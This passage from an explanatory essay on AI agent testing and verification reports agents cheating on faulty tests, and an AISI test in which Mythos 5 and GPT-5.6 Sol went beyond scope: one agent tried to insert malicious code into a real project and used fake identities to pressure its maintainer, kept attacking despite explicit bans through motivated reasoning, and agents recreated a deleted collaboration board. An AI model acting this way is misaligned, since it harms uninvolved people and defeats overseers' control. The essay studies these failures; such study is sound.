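The effect also spread through larger groups. In 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see six neighbours' code, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. It carried over to new problems less reliably. Within one conversation, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem, compared with 32% of those who had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents given a second problem cheated on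 it.

These results may not apply to every model or kind of work. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test.

### The AI Security Institute's incident

In July 2026, agents in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) took actions against real people. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, explains that the institute was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to solve a security challenge such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI tested seven models in a total of 122 runs and found 19 actions outside the scope of the test, spread across 10 of the runs.

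Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent. In the most serious case, that agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. An agent also left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

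AISI had given the agents open internet access and turned off the developers' misuse filters, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. It hadn't told them to avoid deceiving people, because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. In some runs, a mistake in the task description also led the agent to believe that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended scope. But agents went beyond that scope even in some runs where they had the information to solve the challenge as intended, so the mistake doesn't fully explain what happened.

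*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes follow-up simulations for AISI that could not affect anyone outside them. The researchers restarted the most serious run from a summary of the agent's earlier work. When they added 16 statements to the summary indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25.

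The explicit ban made a large difference, but a 12% failure rate is too high for a limit that protects real people. The agent's own judgement was not a reliable safeguard either. When questioned separately, Mythos 5 often said the attack would harm a real person, yet it attacked when it resumed the task with the same information. It also found poor reasons to think the maintainer was simulated. One was that the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers commonly use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", because every invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that let the agent carry on.

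They then tested eight models in 100 simulated security challenges. The table shows how often each model attempted to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge, and the main reason in its reasoning when it did not:

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
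| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

A low rate can have more than one cause. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, but the main reason it gave was practical difficulty, so a more capable model with the same priorities might have found a way. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. However, the newer Anthropic models suspected they were in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 did, so part of their improvement may come from recognising the test.

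### Whether the agents did what they were asked

Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, objects to saying that these agents went rogue. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Machine-learning systems have long found shortcuts that achieve the stated goal in ways their designers didn't intend. In Mitchell's view, talk of rogue AI can hide the human decisions that made the incident possible, and the more immediate danger is that people will deliberately give capable agents the tools to cause harm.

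Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety company Apollo Research, says that agents repeatedly chose routes their operators had not authorised when those routes looked useful. Similar behaviour has appeared in models from several developers, which suggests that it isn't specific to one company's training. Hobbhahn adds that AI companies have multibillion-dollar incentives to prevent it and still can't, but thinks the science is too immature to show whether it is inevitable.

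Mitchell's objection fits the original incident fairly well, because AISI asked for hacking, allowed internet access and gave no instruction against deceiving people. It fits the follow-up less well, because Mythos 5 sometimes attacked after reading an explicit instruction not to. The agents in Kouremetis and colleagues' experiment also broke rules they had been given. In those cases, the agents followed one part of their instructions at the expense of another, so they only partly did what they were asked.

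The objection still matters for deciding who should fix the problem. An agent can cause damage without a hostile aim, and the people who set its task and access can reduce that damage without knowing why it behaves as it does.

### The limits of a test are also a plan

Before a test starts, evaluators decide what the agent may reach, what to tell it and who will watch. These decisions form a plan, and its safety claim is that the test will not harm anyone outside it. The plan can fail at a step the evaluators took for granted.

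In AISI's case, the sandbox separating the agents from the institute's other systems held, and no agent tried to break out. But agents could reach the public through the internet access AISI had given them for downloading tools. AISI relied on the models to use that access only for the task. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. The same plan can therefore be adequate for one agent and fail for a later one.

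Other parts of the plan did not make up for this. General security monitoring raised the alarm on 28 July, three days after the first unsanctioned actions, and AISI then stopped all runs within about an hour. The person who refused the malicious code had no role in the test. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

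Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that a lack of monitoring was the common failure in AISI's incident and similar ones at AI companies. AISI is now adding monitoring that can block actions during a run, tighter controls on internet access, and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route.

These repairs can have faults too. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in a separate incident, because the model's mistaken reasoning made its actions look justified. Removing a route may not be enough either. Scientific American reports that after OpenAI deleted a message board its agents had been using to collaborate, the agents re-created it by another method.

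In October, AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. This is the right standard for containment because evaluators run these tests partly to find out how models behave. The surest way to meet it is to simulate everything outside the test, as the follow-up did, but an agent may notice the simulation. In 89% of the follow-up's runs, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may not reflect what it would do on the real internet.

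## Where every fault can be checked, and where a closed world is too large

The operators of an electricity grid can check what would happen if any one of their power lines failed, because they have a list of the lines. AISI's evaluators could not list everything an agent might do with an internet connection.

### Losing one power line, or three

When a power line fails, its power moves almost instantly to other lines. If one of those overloads, it may switch off and push its power onto the rest, which can black out a whole region. Grid operators therefore follow the N-1 rule, which requires a grid to stay within its limits after losing any one of its N components. To check this, a computer program removes each line in turn from a model of the grid, calculates how much power every other line would carry, and compares the results with the limits.

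The number of cases grows quickly if several lines can fail together. The times below assume a grid of 1,000 lines and a computer that needs a tenth of a second for each case:

| Lines lost together | Cases | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1,000 | 100 seconds |
| Two | 499,500 | About 14 hours |
| Three | 166,167,000 | About 192 days |

Demand changes all day, so operators must keep repeating the check, and an answer that takes 192 days is useless to them. They could split the triples among 1,000 processors and finish in under five hours. They could also skip combinations of lines too far apart to affect one another, but then the search is exhaustive only if they are right about which lines those are.

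Operators prepare for a second failure mainly after the first has happened. Once a line is lost, they have a limited time, typically 30 minutes in North America, to rearrange the flows so that the grid could survive another loss. This works only if they notice the first failure. In Ohio on 14 August 2003, three high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and failed within 36 minutes. The utility's alarm software had stopped working, and its operators did not realise how weak their grid had become. The blackout that followed affected about 50 million people, according to the US-Canadian task force that investigated it. A list of single failures would include the loss of each line, but not the overgrown trees that caused all three losses.

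### Testing combinations of settings

Software testers face the same growth when a program has many settings. NIST researchers give the example of a device with 34 on-off switches, which has 2³⁴, or about 17 billion, possible combinations. At one test a second, trying them all would take about 544 years. However, if no failure depends on more than three switches, 33 well-chosen tests are enough, and if none depends on more than four, 85 are enough.

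So few tests can do this because each one sets all 34 switches and therefore covers 5,984 groups of three at once. A device with only three switches shows how the method works for pairs:

| Test | Switch A | Switch B | Switch C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Off | Off |
| 2 | Off | On | On |
| 3 | On | Off | On |
| 4 | On | On | Off |

The four tests cover all four combinations of any two switches. Trying every combination of all three would take eight tests. The four tests would miss a fault that appears only when all three switches are on.

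The case for combinatorial testing, as NIST calls this method, depends on how many settings real failures involve. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, worked this out from records of past failures. The table shows the share that a tester could have triggered by getting no more than a given number of settings right:

| Settings involved | Medical devices | Web browser | Web server | NASA database |
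|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 66% | 29% | 42% | 68% |
| Up to two | 97% | 76% | 70% | 93% |
| Up to three | 99% | 95% | 89% | 98% |
| Up to four | 100% | 97% | 96% | 100% |

None of the failures involved more than six settings, which is good evidence that testers should cover small combinations first. It is weaker evidence that larger ones are harmless, because a failure that requires eight particular settings may be too rare for anyone to have recorded it. The browser and server figures also show that the right stopping point varies. Testing every pair would have caught nearly all the failures in the medical devices but missed 30% of those in the web server.

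A tester also has to recognise a wrong result, which is easy if the program crashes and much harder if it does not. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about logic bugs, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work. For example, an online shop might let a customer use the same discount code twice without ever crashing. All 33 tests could trigger this bug and still appear to pass. Anthropic tried four ways of using language models to find such bugs, and the simplest ones worked best.

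### Proofs that cover every input

A proof can cover cases that nobody could run one at a time. Suppose a program copies a message of n characters into a space with exactly n positions, numbered from 0. A tester can try messages of 10, 100 and 1,000 characters. A proof that the program never writes outside the space only has to show that the program always stops before position n, whatever n is. If the programmer mistakenly let it write to position n as well, the proof would fail, and the step where it failed would point to the mistake.

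A proof that a program is correct applies to a model of the computer, which may differ from the real one. Binary search, a standard method, finds an entry in a sorted list by repeatedly checking the middle entry and discarding half of the list. It finds the middle by adding the positions of the two ends and dividing by two. Jon Bentley's textbook *Programming Pearls* proved a version of this program correct. In 2006 Joshua Bloch, who had written the version in the Java programming language, reported that both contained the same bug. Bentley's proof was sound for numbers that can grow without limit, but Java's ordinary whole numbers stop at 2,147,483,647, so in a list of more than about a billion entries the sum could become too large and turn negative. The bug had been in Java for about nine years.

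The best-known proof about a complete piece of system software is for seL4, a small operating-system kernel. A kernel is the core program that controls which other programs can use the computer's memory and devices. In 2009 a team in Australia proved that seL4's code could do only what its specification allowed. The kernel had 8,700 lines of code, and the proof took 200,000 lines and 20 person-years, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). The team found 16 bugs by testing the kernel and another 144 while working on the proof.

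The 2009 proof assumed that the hardware, the compiler (the program that turns source code into machine instructions) and a small amount of hand-written machine-level code all worked correctly. Later proofs removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors, and showed that the specification prevents programs from reading or changing data without permission. But the specification does not describe how long each operation takes, so the proofs don't rule out a program learning a secret by timing another program's use of the processor.

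### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Such proofs took too much work for most software developers to attempt. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude wrote proofs for 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs use).

The project began with existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of partly random inputs and check for crashes. Each test enters the library at a particular point, for example by having it read an image file. Claude's task was to prove that no input could make the test fail.

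EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs covering 239 entry points. The claim for each is that the compiled program exits normally on every input smaller than 64 MB, without crashing, making a memory-safety error or failing any of the checks its programmers wrote into it. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no fuzz test could try more than a negligible fraction of them.

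The claim is also limited to a program running on a model of a RISC-V processor, with a model of the Linux operating system and a fixed amount of memory. The program must do one thing at a time and contain all the code it needs, rather than loading some of it at startup. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, lists problems with parallel execution, code loaded at startup, and hardware faults as the risks the proofs don't cover.

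OpenNET puts the total at about 180 million lines of proof, 900 times as many as for seL4, and EconoTimes reports that the work took a few weeks. The comparison overstates the newer project's achievement, because its claim is weaker. The seL4 team proved that the kernel does what its specification describes. The newer claim is only that the library never crashes, which could be true even if the library turned every photograph upside down.

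Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including one in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, that let certain inputs overflow the space set aside for them. This is strong evidence that the proofs check something testing does not. However, the proofs apply only to the repaired code, not to the unrepaired copies already on people's computers.

Choosing the entry points matters as much as the proof. If a library offers 200 functions and its fuzz tests use 20 of them, the other 180 may contain any number of bugs. The claim also doesn't cover a program that uses one of the 20 in an unusual way or passes it a 65 MB file.

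### From the model to the machine people use

Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, quotes Anthropic's acknowledgement that most people use x86 or ARM processors and load a standard library called glibc when the program starts. A bug in the source code would often show up on these machines as well as on RISC-V, so the RISC-V proofs are still useful evidence. But the compiled programs contain different instructions, and a proof about one set does not carry over to another.

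Leip's company, the security firm Zellic, worked with V12 on proofs for x86, where even simple programs are hard to check. For example, a routine that compares two pieces of text has 14 instructions in the RISC-V version and 316 in the version glibc chose for Zellic's x86 machine. Their first published proof covers every run of a small program from the moment Linux starts it, and shows that any run that reaches the program's main part ends in the specified way. It doesn't rule out a crash before that, while glibc is setting up. The proof also assumes a particular model of processor, and it assumes that Linux never refuses the program memory and that nothing outside the program interferes with it.

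*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a November 2026 Google project in which AI agents proved security properties of the code library behind the Signal messaging service, in the form that runs on ARM processors. One property is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a user's current keys cannot use them to read earlier messages. A no-crash proof could not have established this, because a library that leaked those messages might run for years without crashing.

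The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specification and processor description, which people have to trust. At 100 lines an hour, a reviewer could read those 26,000 lines in 260 hours but would need 65,000 hours to read the proofs.

A small program called a proof checker verifies every step of a proof, so nobody needs to read it. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs is an especially good use of language models because if a model writes nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

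A proof checker cannot determine whether the specification is the right one. Suppose a developer asks an agent to write a payment program, specify it and prove it correct. The agent might specify only that the program always finishes, and then prove that. The checker would accept the proof even if the program paid the wrong people. In Google's project, people guided the agent that wrote the specifications, and the agents that wrote the proofs had to prove the approved version. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue more generally that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty moves to writing specifications and choosing assumptions. Their employer sells verification services, but the argument does not depend on that.

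Some software has no exact specification. OpenNET reports that Anthropic's project also produced an interpreter for part of Python, with a proof that it follows a formal account of the language's behaviour. The researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both this interpreter and the standard one. The results matched 99.95% of the time, and the remaining programs, about 850, all differed in ways that were already known. The proof covered every program in that part of the language, but the evidence that the formal account described Python had to come from testing.

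Testing a proved program can also show what the proof does not cover. A post on kirancodes.me describes lean-zip, a data-compression program that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct. According to jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), 105 million test runs found no memory errors in the program's own code, but they did find two bugs outside the part that the proofs cover. One was in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need to run.

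### A collision-avoidance agent

Proofs can also cover an agent if it is small and somebody can describe its surroundings exactly. ACAS Xu, a system that keeps drones from colliding with other aircraft, repeatedly takes in the position and speed of a nearby aircraft and chooses one of five instructions: carry on, turn gently left or right, or turn sharply left or right. It fits the definition of an agent because each choice follows from what both aircraft have done since the previous choice.

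An early prototype looked up its instructions in a table of about two gigabytes. To save space, researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table. The system picks a network according to its previous instruction and how soon the two aircraft will be at the same height. The network's five inputs are the distance between the aircraft, two angles and two speeds.

These numbers can vary continuously, so there are infinitely many situations, but the network handles them in a finite number of ways. Each of its 300 internal units adds up its inputs and outputs the total if it is positive (the unit is "on") or zero otherwise (the unit is "off"). While the same units stay on, the network's outputs change linearly with its inputs, so a computer can check a whole region of situations with linear algebra. There are 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, patterns of on and off units, but a program can rule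 out enormous groups of them without listing them.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built such a program and described it in *Reluplex*. They checked ten properties, each on one or more of the networks. One was that a network never chooses "carry on" when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance, angle and speed. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks to which the property applied. It found counterexamples to some of the other properties and ran out of time on a few checks. By 2021 the best programs in an annual competition could settle nearly all of 186 standard questions about these networks within about two minutes each.

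Each of these checks covers a single instruction. Whether the aircraft collide depends on a series of instructions, and each one changes the next network's input. A system could give a sensible instruction each time and still cause a collision by switching between left and right.

Bak and Tran (2022) checked the whole sequence in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*. They divided the possible situations into small cells, started from the cells in which the aircraft had come too close, and worked backwards to find every cell that could lead there. The system is safe if none of the cells they find includes a situation in which the aircraft begin safely apart. If one does, the cells may be too large, so they made them smaller and repeated the search.

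They made the problem easier for the system by assuming perfect sensors, a drone that obeys instantly, and another aircraft that only flies straight. Even so, they found starting positions from which the original networks let the aircraft collide. If the other aircraft could also turn, it could still fly straight, so all of these collisions would remain possible and there might be more. The collisions show that the main safety claim, which five years of proofs about single instructions had left open, was false for these networks. The networks imitate an early prototype, so the result does not show that the finished ACAS Xu is unsafe.

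If Bak and Tran had found no collisions, their proof would have covered only aircraft that fly straight. It would have been exhaustive in the same limited sense as an attack graph, which contains only the attacks somebody entered.

### Go has complete rules and too many games

The board game Go needs no such simplifying assumptions. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid and capture groups by surrounding them, and the rules cover every possible position. There are about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions and far more possible games, just as a war game has far more lines of play than events.

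A game with a large number of positions can sometimes still be checked completely. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, and in 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that neither side can force a win. They needed to examine only about 10¹⁴ positions, because proving that a player can avoid losing requires only one good reply to each of the opponent's moves. The same saving in Go would still leave far too many positions to check.

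Go is harder to check than ACAS Xu, even though Go has a finite number of possible inputs and ACAS Xu has infinitely many. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 adjustable numbers and treats large regions of its inputs alike. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, combines a network that has tens of millions of adjustable numbers with a search through possible future moves. Moving one stone by one point can decide whether a large group survives, so a checker has no large regions to treat at once.

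Nobody can therefore prove that KataGo has no serious weakness, and in 2022 researchers trained a program that found one. The program gets KataGo to surround a small group of the program's stones with a ring, then surrounds the ring. KataGo does not detect the threat until it is too late to save the ring. This "cyclic" attack won 97% of games against a 2022 version of KataGo, even though KataGo plays far better than any human and a novice can easily learn to defend against the attack.

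In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defenses against the attack. The first was already part of KataGo's training. From December 2022, its developer started a small share of practice games from hand-written positions that contained the attack. The resulting versions defended well against the original attacker but lost to new attackers trained against them.

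One of the new attacks, the "gift" attack, did not use a ring. KataGo needlessly gave its opponent two stones, as if it could then capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position prevented the recapture. The attacker used this to rescue a group that had looked dead. KataGo's developer added positions from this attack and from a newer cyclic attack to the training in February 2024. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker, which beat the May 2024 version with a larger, longer ring.

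For the second defence, they repeated the process nine times. In each round, KataGo trained against the latest attacker until it stopped improving, and then the attacker trained against the new KataGo. The final KataGo beat all eight earlier attackers almost every time. It still often lost to the ninth, and to a separate attacker that had never played any of the intermediate versions.

| Version of KataGo | Attack | Positions KataGo examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
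|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | Original ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| December 2023, hand-written positions | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023, hand-written positions | New ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, more positions added | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Separate attacker | 512 | 81% |

The win rates are not directly comparable, because KataGo generally defends better when it examines more positions. The defences did help. At 65,536 positions a move, the version that followed the undefended program after nine rounds won more than half its games against the ninth attacker, and the separate attacker needed much more training to succeed when KataGo searched more positions. But KataGo is already superhuman at 64 positions a move, and a program that strong should not lose 42% of its games to an opponent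 whose trick a novice can learn to stop.

Attacking also took less computing power than defending. The separate attacker used less than 5% of the computing power that went into training the version it beat, the gift attacker used 6%, and the ninth attacker used 26%.

The third defence changed the network's design. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, and this might have made it bad at recognising a ring that stretches across the board. Tseng and colleagues trained a professional-level Go program with a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly, but cyclic attacks beat it too.

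Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should be one of the easier places to build a program without such weaknesses. The attacker can make only legal moves, the program is much stronger than any human, and the attack can be blocked without making the program play worse in other games. But attackers also have advantages in Go. The researchers could query KataGo's network as often as they liked and play enormous numbers of practice games against a copy that never changed, whereas an intruder who tried this against a company's computers would probably be detected. The amount of training these attacks needed is therefore a poor guide to how much attacks in other settings would need. The finished attacks don't require the same access, since a human expert learned to carry them out.

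With the network's design ruled out as the cause, Tseng and colleagues suspect the way these programs are trained. KataGo learns mainly by playing against itself, so its opponent has the same weaknesses and seldom creates the positions that would expose them.

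## What a search that finds nothing proves

Nobody can prove that KataGo has no further weaknesses, and the same is true of most AI agents. But if a tester runs an agent many times and it never fails, the number of tests limits how often it could fail, provided that future use resembles the tests.

### The rule of three

If a system fails with probability p on each use, independently of other uses, then n tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 5%, a run of 300 clean tests would happen about twice in ten million tries, so a tester who saw one could safely rule out that failure rate. But the tester could not rule out a rate of 0.1%, because such a run would then happen 74% of the time.

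The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, if n tests find no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. After 300 clean tests, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million clean tests. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

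The 95% describes the method. If a system's true failure rate were above 1%, fewer than one tester in 20 would see 300 clean tests. This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that this particular system fails less than 1% of the time. That probability also depends on what the tester had reason to believe before testing.

The tests also have to be independent. If a tester writes ten prompts and makes 30 trivial variations of each, and the variations always give the same result, there are really only ten tests. The bound is then about 26%. (The approximation 3/n would give 30%, because it is rough for so few tests.)

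### Many uses of a system that rarely fails

The probability of at least one failure in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 63% over 100 attempts and 95% over 300. A system that passed 300 tests could therefore have a 95% chance of failing at least once in its next 300 uses. That is the worst case the bound allows. The real figure may be far lower, but the tests cannot rule out 95%.

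A developer who wants 95% confidence that the chance of any failure during deployment is below 5% needs about 58 tests without a failure for every expected use. For an agent that will do 1,000 jobs, that means about 58,000 tests.

### An attacker chooses the next case

When failures happen by accident, tests can resemble future use quite well, since a tester can sample real requests. An attacker instead picks the inputs that cause failures. For example, an email assistant might obey hidden instructions only when they contain one odd phrase, which appears in one message in a million. A tester who tried 300,000 ordinary messages would have a 74% chance of seeing no failure, but an attacker who discovered the phrase would put it in every message and make the assistant fail every time.

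The attacker's attempts are not independent either, because each refusal helps the attacker choose the next wording. CAISI's red teamers, for example, developed new attacks that succeeded far more often than older ones against the same model. A failure rate therefore depends on who supplies the cases as well as on the system.

The rule of three is more defensible when testers count attackers instead of attempts. If 30 red teams work independently for a week each and none gets through, up to about 10% of similar teams might still succeed. But 30 teams cost far more than 30 prompts, and the result doesn't apply to a better team or one given a month.

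### Faults seen exactly once

The rule of three treats all failures alike. A developer who repairs faults as they turn up also wants to know how likely the next test is to reveal a new kind. The standard estimate comes from wartime codebreaking. I. J. Good published it in 1953, reporting on work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, according to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025). If f₁ kinds of fault have each appeared exactly once in n tests, the Good–Turing estimate is

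chance that the next test reveals a new kind ≈ f₁/n.

This is because any one of the n tests could have come last. That test would have revealed a new kind of fault only if no other test had shown the same fault, which is true of exactly f₁ of the n tests. The next test should therefore have about an f₁/n chance of revealing a new kind of fault.

Here are two agents that each failed 20 times in 200 runs:

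| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of fault | 2 (seen 12 and 8 times) | 20 (seen once each) |
| Kinds seen exactly once | 0 | 20 |
| Estimated chance of a new kind on the next run | 0% | 10% |

Both fail in 10% of runs. Repairing the known faults should remove nearly all of agent A's failures but hardly any of agent B's.

Agent A's 0% is only an estimate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − γ, the estimate is wrong by no more than

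1/n + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ)/n).

At 95% confidence, that is 36 percentage points for 200 tests and 5 points for 10,000. Errors are usually much smaller, because the guarantee has to hold for every possible mixture of common and rare faults. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, simulated a program with 20 equally common bugs. After 50 bug encounters, the estimate averaged 8.1% and the true chance of meeting an unseen bug averaged 7.7%. The estimate, which they call an upper bound, is one only on average. In individual samples of 50 encounters, it was at least as high as the true chance only 57% of the time, so a cautious developer should add a margin.

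If testers have found no faults, f₁ and the estimate are both zero, which is no help. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) instead counted the different paths that a program takes through its code, which are more common than faults. A fuzzer, or program that runs fuzz tests, tried 63.6 million inputs on an image-processing library over 12 hours without a crash, and 447 paths occurred exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore about seven in a million. Böhme treated a new kind of crash as a new path, so the estimated chance of such a crash could be no higher.

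The rule of three would give a tighter limit on crashes, about five in 100 million, if the inputs were independent. The path count is more useful for deciding when to stop. After another 12 hours, the expected wait for a new path had grown from about a minute and a half to 15 minutes, and Böhme suggests that the tester should probably stop at that point.

Böhme points out that these figures apply only to inputs the fuzzer can generate. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas apply the same fraction to beta testers' reports to estimate the share of users who will meet an unseen defect. This requires testers to report every encounter with a defect. If a bug tracker merges duplicates, every defect appears once and the estimate is always 100%.

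Repairs can also make the estimate outdated. If a crash at sign-in stops 30% of testers, they will report it many times, so the crash adds nothing to f₁. Once the developer fixes it, those testers reach the rest of the program and may find defects that the estimate left out.

Developers often check their results after every batch and stop when the estimate looks low enough, which makes them more likely to stop when the estimate is low by chance. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) designed an upper bound that stays valid however often the developer checks it. On records of real coding agents, it was tighter than a standard Good–Turing bound that ignored the repeated checking.

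The method lets the developer decide what counts as a new kind of failure. One sensible definition is a failure that the existing fixes would not have prevented. If a developer counts every unwanted deletion as the same kind, fewer kinds will appear only once, and the estimate will fall even though the agent is no safer.

### What more searching finds

Even if surprises become rare, a larger search may still find some. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied how much larger it has to be, using more than four years of processor time on nearly 300 open-source programs. Doubling the number of machines halved the time needed to find known bugs again. On 25 programs with known vulnerabilities, 512 machines would need less than a minute to find what one machine found in five hours and 40 minutes. But each additional vulnerability found in the same time required exponentially more machines.

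This happens when some bugs are far rarer than others. If each remaining bug is half as likely to turn up as the one before, each discovery takes about twice as many inputs as the last, and finding ten more bugs takes about 1,000 times as many.

Böhme and Falk rescaled the timings of ordinary runs instead of running hundreds of machines together. They assumed that coordination adds no overhead, so new discoveries would take more computing resources than they estimated. Their evidence is stronger for reaching new parts of a program's code than for finding vulnerabilities, which they could count individually only in the set of 25 programs.

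The result is encouraging for defenders who have already searched hard, because an attacker with the same fuzzer and twice the machines will probably find little that they missed. But the attacker may have a better fuzzer. When Böhme and Falk asked practitioners about the findings, the security researcher Cornelius Aschermann replied that better ways of generating inputs and using feedback can reduce the resources needed to find bugs by orders of magnitude.

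### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

A small test can miss a failure that the developer already knows to worry about. A model that passes 1,000 test queries may receive billions after release. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Anthropic, presents a method for estimating how a model will behave at that larger scale.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same query may get 999 refusals and one harmful answer. The researchers measured each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a specified bad output. This reveals near misses that a pass-or-fail result would hide. They then fitted a line to the ten highest probabilities.

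Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. The method assumes that, for large n,

ln(1/n) = aψ + b, where ψ = −ln(−ln Q(n)),

and estimates a and b from the ten queries. In practice, this means that each tenfold increase in n multiplies the logarithm of Q(n) by the same fraction. In this invented example, the power of ten shrinks by a third each time:

| Number of queries (n) | Probability for the riskiest query | Source |
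|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶, or 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or about 1 in 60 | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% when they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000. Some misses were very large, which raised the average error to a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

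Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses other wordings of the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled full answers and looked for a key word. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the riskiest query's success rate would be above 50%.

They also forecast the chance that at least one answer would be harmful when each query gets a single answer. If query i has elicitation probability pᵢ, this is

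1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

With 10,000 queries that each have a 1 in 10,000 chance, the total is again about 63%, although no single query looks dangerous.

The method should not be trusted against people who adapt, because the same automated process produced all the queries for a substance, and the larger set differed from the sample only in size. A forecast could also fail if users start doing something new with the model, or if the ten riskiest queries in the sample happen to be unusual. The experiments extrapolated by a factor of at most a few thousand, whereas going from 1,000 queries to a billion means extrapolating by a factor of a million. Someone also has to specify the bad behaviour first, so the method can't forecast a kind of failure nobody has thought of.

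### The cost of finding a jailbreak

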